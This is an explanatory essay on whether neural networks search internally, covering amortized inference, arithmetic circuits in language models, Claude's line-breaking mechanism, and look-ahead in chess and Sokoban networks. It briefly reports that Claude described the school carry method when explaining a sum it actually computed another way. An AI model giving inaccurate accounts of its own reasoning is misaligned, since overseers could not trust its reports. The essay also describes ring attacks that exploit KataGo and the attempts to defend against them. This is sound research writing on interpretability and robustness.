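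Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve BT4 further by having it play itself without search and learn from the results. Their best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and some of that gain is probably luck because they picked it from many versions. They also tested the original network on forced checkmates. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

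The network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because they require more correct moves, but the individual moves also seem to be harder for it to find. Solving a mate in five means finding the first move and then solving a mate in four. If those remaining positions are about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a mate in one.

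Puzzle skill was also a poor guide to playing strength. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of a large test set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

### What search still adds

The best way to measure how much search contributes is to test the same network with and without it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, combined a network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network gives each possible move a prior probability and estimates who is winning. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path down a tree of moves, choosing the move with the highest *Q* + *U* at each step. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and *U* is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program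 updates the averages along the path. After many simulations, the program favors the moves it visited most.

Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the winner of the game, so the network in effect amortizes the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats.

After 40 days and 29 million games of this, the raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move. With search and five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185. The table adds three chess systems. Ruoss and colleagues measured AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo Zero) and an older Leela network, both with 400 simulations per move. *CHSM8* measured ChessLFM, whose search takes about 30 times as long as a single pass. The scales differ, so only the gains within each row are meaningful.

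| System | Game | Policy alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela (older network) | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| ChessLFM | Chess | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

Search made each of these networks much stronger, even though they had already learned a great deal. But the gains don't measure how much of the search is impossible to amortize, because a larger or better-trained network might need less search.

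Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute it takes to replace search at play time. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then had the snapshots for the 9×9 board play with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions and recorded how well they played. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed at play time by a factor of about 15. This held down to a tree with a single position, which is the network playing without search. At that rate, cutting play-time compute by a factor of 512 would take about 200 times as much training compute.

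Jones had expected compute to improve play much more when spent at play time than in training. He attributes the nearly even exchange to the fact that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize over the whole distribution. But Hex on a 9×9 board is a small game, and one graphics card could train a model to near-perfect play in about three hours. The exchange rate might be much worse in a game where training can't get close to perfect play.

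### The amortization gap

Statisticians have a precise measure of what a network loses by answering directly. The amortization gap is the extra loss from using the network's λ for an observation when the best λ in the same family was available:

gap(x) = KL( q(z; f_φ(x)) ‖ p(z | x) ) − KL( q(z; λ\*(x)) ‖ p(z | x) )

Suppose training in the earlier example had stopped slightly early, at w = 0.45. For x = 3, the network would return 1.35 instead of 1.5, and the gap, which is the square of the difference, would be 0.0225. For x = 30, far outside the usual range, the gap would be 2.25, a hundred times larger. The direct method is as accurate at 30 as at 3 if it runs for long enough.

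Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in networks that model images. They compared the λ that the network gave for an image with the result of optimizing λ for that image alone until it stopped improving. With simple bell curves as the family, the average gap was 1.34 nats (the unit of the loss −ln *p*) for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.47 for simplified color photographs. On the photographs, the gap was more than twice the error from using bell curves at all. A larger network reduced the gap to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing. All of these gaps were measured on training images, so the network fell short even on images it had already seen.

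A common remedy is to use the network's answer as a starting point and then improve it with a few steps of direct optimization, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes. Starting from 1.35, two steps of the earlier procedure give 1.425 and then 1.4625. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly starts from its network's suggestions. The 412-point difference between DeepMind's chess network and Stockfish is also a kind of amortization gap, though measured in playing strength rather than nats.

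### Amortizing the fitting of a model

The chess networks handle one game with fixed rules, but amortization can cover a much wider range of problems. Prior-fitted networks, for example, take a whole dataset as input and predict new cases from it, a task that would normally require fitting a statistical model to the dataset by optimization.

Suppose a network is trained to predict a coin's eleventh flip from its first ten, using millions of coins whose probabilities of heads are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Among the coins that give seven heads in ten flips, about two thirds will give heads next, so the network minimizes its loss by predicting heads with probability ⅔ whenever it sees seven heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, (7 + 1)/(10 + 2). The network can learn this answer from how often heads comes next in the training data, and doesn't have to represent the possible coins or weigh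 them against each other.

In general, the network learns to approximate the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here *D* is the dataset, *x* a new case, *y* its unknown label, and θ ranges over the processes that might have produced the data. Computing the integral would mean weighting every θ by how well it explains *D*. TabPFN, the best-known of these networks, works on tables of data. Its developers trained it on artificial datasets generated from random networks of causes and effects, about 130 million of them according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). Given a real table, it predicts the missing labels in a single forward pass. *α-PFN* (2026) explains that any learning from the new table happens during that pass, without gradient descent.

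These networks work well. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes TabPFN and a similar network, TabICL, as the current frontier for prediction from tables. But their answers depend on the artificial data they trained on. If nearly all real coins are fair, ⅔ is a bad prediction after seven heads, but the coin network would still predict it. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee correct Bayesian behavior when the tasks change.

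A prior-fitted network is also harder to classify than the function that halves its input. It takes a new problem each time and returns a solution, which is close to Wentworth's description of general-purpose search, at least for tables. It might compute the solution with a direct formula, or its successive layers might carry out the steps of an iterative fitting procedure. Millidge mentioned transformers that solve linear regression problems given in their input as a possible early case of such iterative fitting.

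### What "searchless" leaves open

The same uncertainty applies to the chess networks. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can distill an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm into a transformer, but they measured only how closely the network's evaluations and moves agree with Stockfish's, not whether it follows a similar algorithm. They considered that a transformer might carry out successive search steps in successive layers, and they varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping its total size fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers would help, up to a point, both an internal search and a system that recognized complicated patterns by building them up from simpler ones.

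BT4's trouble with long mates is also ambiguous. A search that looked only a few moves ahead would fail on them, but so would learned patterns, since long mates are probably rarer in the training games and less alike. With 15 layers and 191 million parameters, the network is large enough for either, or for some of both. Miłosz and colleagues mention evidence from inside Leela's networks that the networks represent later moves, which playing strength alone could not have shown.

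## Task-specific heuristics and memorized procedures

A network can answer correctly by combining many rules, none of which could give the answer alone. Researchers have studied this most closely in arithmetic, where several quite different methods lead to the same answer.

### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four language models that complete problems like "226 − 68 =". Their main example, Llama3-8B, treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single step. They ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to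 the end of the problem. Neurons in the second half of the network then work out the result. Each neuron computes a single number from its input, and a high number can raise the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation.

About nine in ten of these neurons follow a rule that a person can recognize. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second rule favors numbers ending in 8, and a third favors numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules both support 158, 168 and 178, but the third supports only 158 of these. Each rule supports many wrong answers, but the right answer gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag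 of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order.

Switching off all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 points on average, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because the other rules still favored the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training that the team checked. More rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to the ones it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the correct answer less total support.

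Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the neurons into categories that make sense to people, and that the network may not use the same categories. They add that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths made of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable property. One path estimates the size of the sum. In it, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. In it, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so 95 gets the most support. The network never carries a 1 or tries out possible sums, but the last-digit path does use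 a small lookup table of memorized single-digit sums.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned from people's explanations how to explain addition, which is a separate skill from adding.

*Circuit Tracing* introduced the method behind these results, which follows the computation through a replacement model that only approximates parts of the original. Changing a feature and observing the output is therefore better evidence than the traced path alone. The researchers did this with the feature for adding a 6 and a 9, which is also active in texts that contain no sums. One of these texts cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the model can compute the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9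 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A rule that computes something very narrow can thus be useful in many kinds of text.

Other rules fail in cases that are easy to describe. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to account for a carry before it has written the digits that cause it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models check only one column to the right. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, which carries only if the units column carries too. With two numbers, 9 is the only column total that requires checking another column, and 10% of random digit pairs add up to 9. With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 3, so any total ending in 7, 8 or 9 requires checking another column, which is 30% of cases. The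 models did fairly well at adding two numbers but failed with more.

### Networks that learned one algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that uses the same method for every input. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorized those and did badly on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all of the others right.

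The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face. For a whole number *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Standard trigonometry then adds the angles for *a* and *b*:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network computes the sine in a similar way and gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly

Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

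Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, so with equal weights the right answer scores 5. A single value of *k* would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is almost exactly 113. With all five values, the same answer scores about 1.4 out of 5. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly.

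The network built up this algorithm gradually while it still relied on memorized pairs. It lost the pairs later because the training also penalized large parameters.

The network has already computed the angle for a + b when it scores the 113 candidates, and comparing that angle with each *c* only converts it back into a number. Similarly, the rules in Llama3-8B favor 158 without checking whether 158 + 68 makes 226. If scoring every candidate and returning the best counted as search, even a program that only recorded which words tend to follow which would be searching, because every next-token predictor ends by scoring its whole vocabulary.

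The line between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add them much as the clock network does. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes a language model that adds 6 and 8 on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Experiments that steer the model's activity along the circles support this account. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features like these as only part of the mechanism. The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 looks like a separate rule when studied alone, but it and its neighbors could be points on a circle of period 10.

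Some of what now looks like a bundle of heuristics may be an algorithm that nobody has recognized yet, because recognizing one depends heavily on the tools used to analyze the network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a mathematical transform suited to multiplication to study a network that multiplies modulo a prime, a task that had seemed to need a messier method than addition. It found that the network replaces each number with an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a clean result in one network holds for others. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same modular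 sums.

### How Claude decides to break a line

The line-breaking mechanism that Scott Alexander cited is an algorithm that a large language model learned from ordinary text. Emails, court rulings and computer code often have a fixed line width, so estimating when a line will end helps a model predict them. The model receives only a list of tokens, without the margin that a person can see.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model estimates how many characters are already on the current line, infers the line width from earlier lines, and calculates how much room is left. It then compares that room with the length of the word it predicts next. In one example, the lines were up to 50 characters long and the current line had 42. The next word was "aluminum" and needed 10 characters, including the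 space before it and the period after it, so the model predicted a new line.

The comparison uses the rotating curves that Alexander described. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so those heads respond strongly when the margin is near. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate the remaining room fairly precisely. The model represents that estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The researchers replaced the character count with a different one and found that this changed whether the model broke the line, which confirmed that the count mattered.

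The same steps work for widths from 15 to 150 characters, so this is much more like an algorithm than a list of cases. But the first layer uses a rule of thumb to estimate the character count. It mainly multiplies the number of tokens by four, their average length, and then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

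None of this is search, because the model compares one expected word with the available room. A more thorough method would consider every word that might come next and move the probability of those too long to fit onto the new line. The researchers found that Claude doesn't seem to do this. (In rhyming verse, Claude does appear to consider candidate words in advance.)

The geometry may not extend to counting in general. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models on tasks such as tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves when the model could read the quantity from nearby tokens. The representations were more complicated or had no clear structure when the model had to combine information from different positions or extract the quantity from meaning.

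### Procedures learned from documents

Another way to find out how a model solves problems is to ask which training documents helped it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changed. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result:

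influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L* is the loss on document *x*, and *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer. The matrix *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The right-hand part of the formula, with the minus sign, estimates how the parameters would move if the document counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer's log-probability.

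The team scored 5 million documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations, and the models wrote out their steps. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, it appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained answers to individual steps, so the low rates weren't due to the answers being missing.

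Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such pattern. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or a formula.

This is good evidence against retrieval of stored answers, but the team scored only a sample of the training data. They acknowledge that the sample might have missed the most influential documents for reasoning if those are very rare, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their method also leaves out fine-tuning and treats attention as fixed. It identifies what a model learned from but doesn't show which computation the model performs.

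A memorized procedure differs from a stored answer because it can be applied to new cases. Someone who remembers that the slope is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) can take the points (1, 2) and (4, 11) and get 9/3 = 3 without having seen those points before. This procedure doesn't search, because it produces 3 without considering alternatives such as 2 or 4. People already found the formula, so the model only has to apply it. But a model can also memorize a procedure that does search, such as factoring a number by trial and error, and a model that follows such a procedure in its written working is searching.

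### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

An essay from March 2026 proposed that language models as a whole work somewhat like this. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly, but thought they did not. The essay suggested that this is because a model is a giant lookup table of small circuits. Each circuit takes few serial steps, and a network can store far more circuits than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A quick parallel computation picks which ones to use. The author's impression was that models tend to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to build a new strategy.

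On this account, a model can be very broad without general-purpose search. The author suspected that such search needs long serial computation on a world model, and that writing out reasoning is a poor substitute because each token passes on only about ten bits. The author also conceded that long chains of thought might make the argument moot.

Readers accepted much of the description but disputed the conclusions. One pointed out that people also have limited short-term memory and often act on habit, but can still reason. Several argued that shallow circuits can combine into something quite different from the parts, just as simple logic gates can make up any program. The essay's most hopeful idea was that safety training might be able to check nearly every circuit in a model, but by the same argument, harmless circuits could still combine into a harmful whole.

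Some evidence suggests that networks reuse circuits in this way. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger network, and trained that network mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the addition circuits for both tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that add 4 and 5 can lead the model to write 9, but in (4 + 5) × 3 they supply an intermediate result for the multiplication.

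The figure of ten bits per token also drew a strong objection. When a model writes a new token, attention lets it read the internal states it computed at every earlier position, as well as the tokens themselves. In GPT-3 each of these states is a list of 12,288 numbers per layer, so the memory is much larger than the essay assumed. But a layer can only use states from the layers below it, so a result computed near the top of the network can't return to the bottom unless the model writes it down. This still limits the number of serial steps the model can take without writing.

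*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about behavior alone, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that rarity will hurt models' performance more than people's, so changing the rules of chess should hurt a model's play more than a person's. The word "similar" is the claim's weak point, because Claude uses the same rule for a sum and a journal citation, which look nothing alike. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects more generally that calling a model a lookup table wrongly suggests that it can't generalize, and cites evidence that models can learn general algorithms.

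### Superhuman play with a blind spot

Rules that fail in some positions can still produce superhuman results. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with tree search as AlphaGo Zero does, and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

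The attacking program loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He could also win after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attack soon stopped working, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a more thorough defense, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. One result in the table comes from the project's web page, *Iterated adversarial training*. The amount of search is the number of simulations KataGo ran before each move.

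| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's search | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | None | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Defended, May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Defended, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
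| Defended, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker's ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | New ring attack | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | Same new attack | 4,096 | 4% | *Iterated adversarial training* |

More search helps, and it helped a great deal against the new ring attack. But even 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, did not protect the original version. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search it guides may not explore the relevant moves enough to find the capture.

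These games show that KataGo's network hasn't learned a rule for group safety that covers rings, although human beginners can learn one easily. The defended networks learned to handle the particular rings they had trained on but still lost to variants that look almost the same to a person. The games don't prove that KataGo's network uses a collection of heuristics, because nobody has fully worked out how it judges whether a group of stones is safe.

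Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board. They trained a transformer to professional strength, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never face an opponent that tries to exploit the weakness.

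## Look-ahead inside networks that play games

A strong move doesn't show how a network found it, so researchers have looked inside game-playing networks for look-ahead, an internal representation of later moves that affects the choice of the present one. Look-ahead alone doesn't establish search, because a network could follow one line of play without comparing it to any other. But searching through sequences of moves requires representing later moves, so it makes sense to test for look-ahead first.

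### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose *g* is the list of numbers that a network holds for one square of a board. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer *k*, such as "up" or "left", and gives that answer the score

score_k = w_k · g

Training adjusts the probe's weights until the right answer usually scores highest, while the network stays fixed. If the probe can then identify a move that the player will make several turns later, the network contains information about that move.

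The probe might have learned to work out the move by itself. To check this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw board, and see how much worse it does. A harder problem is that the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained an agent to find food in a large simulated landscape. They could decode its future position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, and took this as a strong sign of planning. But if an agent travels regular routes between remembered patches of food, its future position is predictable even if it chooses each step as it goes.

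An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the representation of the later move and measure the effect on the present one. They can add the probe's weights for a different answer to *g*, giving *g* + w_k. Or they can use activation patching, the method from the study of Llama3-8B's arithmetic, which here means copying in activity from a run on a slightly different position.

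The two kinds of evidence can disagree. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, collected both for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The table's prediction score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false predictions. The last column gives the share of interventions that changed the network's action as intended.

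| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but using it to edit the network hardly affects the agent. The network may still use the information, because the probe may have picked up signals that merely accompany the ones the network uses. The same group later had much more success redirecting the agent's own movements by editing individual parts of the network directly, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one.

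### Later moves in Leela Chess Zero

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero is a good test of whether a network has to plan in order to predict a planner's output, because it learned from a tree search run by an earlier Leela model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square.

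The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those the main network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the correct continuation. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

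To get a second position to copy activity from, they made many small random changes to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, and kept those that greatly affected the main network's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they patched one square at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct first move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55. In the example, the network's choice of the knight move depends heavily on what it stores on h4, where no piece will land until two moves later.

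They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the matching heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square, which should hide the move's consequences. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

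Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence for look-ahead in these positions, but little evidence about ordinary ones, because the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the researchers filtered the puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, so their results don't establish even the weakest claim about search.

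One critic argued that the network might simply recognize patterns that span several moves. A pattern such as "knight sacrifice, then rook mate on the open file" applies only if the rook can reach the right square, so a network that recognized it would also need information about that square. One of the researchers replied that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead might account for only a small part of its strength. The two disagreed mainly about whether recognizing such a pattern is sharply distinct from calculating.

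### Whether Leela compares lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to longer puzzles. The fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle, and there were faint traces of the seventh. The attention head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responded to how the landing squares of successive moves were related, whether those moves came early or late in the puzzle. This is some evidence for a mechanism that works at several depths, which is more compact than a separate pattern for each. But the network relied on different heads depending on whether the line ended in checkmate, so it doesn't seem to use a single procedure.

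To test whether the network compares candidate moves, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, to each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting one line by patching the square of its third move often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This comparison of two candidates satisfies the weakest claim about search. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

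Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied the same question in BT4, the stronger Leela network. They used a replacement model to identify features such as "this square is within reach of the opponent's rook". For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, 7% of the features on either list were on both, or about 13 features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2%. In those positions, switching off a feature for one move also strongly affected later features for that move but barely affected those for the other.

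They call this parallel reasoning. It suggests that the network works out the case for each move separately and at the same time, as a search without a tree might. However, the network's last step scores each move from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, so some of the separation comes from the architecture. A set of heuristics would also produce separate support for each answer, as the rules in Llama3-8B did for different numbers. The comparison counts as search only if the scores come from evaluating what each move leads to.

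In one of their examples, BT4 seems unlikely to have evaluated the moves thoroughly. White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gave another move, a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7%. A procedure that tried each move and checked for mate would not have depended on that pawn. The researchers traced the original low probability to features concerned with defense.

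### When other tendencies override the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They calculated which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped after each layer. Often the correct answer to a puzzle ranked first in the middle of the network, but another move ranked first by the end. Using the same filters for both groups, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

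The earlier experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, which is evidence against the obvious explanation, a failure of look-ahead. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and cutting the same connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In most cases the network had replaced a forcing move, such as a check or a sacrifice, with a quiet one.

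Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the forgetting. They estimated which direction in the network's activity corresponded to guarding against the opponent's threats, and shifted the activity in the opposite direction in one of the last layers. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change added 519 correct solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful.

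The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. When the researchers ran the search that Leela's training uses on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so a network that predicted this search well would have played that move. The network's second output estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and kept the one with the better estimate would nearly always have corrected the mistake.

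In these positions, the network's final choice depends on the combined strength of its look-ahead and its learned preferences, which may support different moves. A search would instead return the candidate that its own evaluation favors. Leela provides good evidence for look-ahead and some evidence for the weakest claim about search. The attention head that works at several depths hints at a more general procedure for chess, but nobody has identified a complete one.

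### A network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have a much more complete explanation of how a network plans in Sokoban. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network with three layers that run three times before each action. The layers also keep their internal state from one action to the next, so a plan can develop over time. The network received rewards for solving levels but had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty, while the next best design solved 96%.

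Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, looking for good performance on new levels, efficient learning from limited data, and improvement with extra time to think. They did so partly because they weren't sure a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly. Block's argument against behaviorism applies here, since a system could have all three properties without planning. Extra time is still an interesting test, because a fixed rule that maps each position to a move would not improve with it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version of the agent whose success rate rose by 4.7% when it was held still for six steps at the start of a level. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

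In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network by training probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes' predictions for a whole board often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes at first ran into obstacles, and the network then replaced them with longer ones that worked. Sometimes it reassigned a box to a different target. The routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once.

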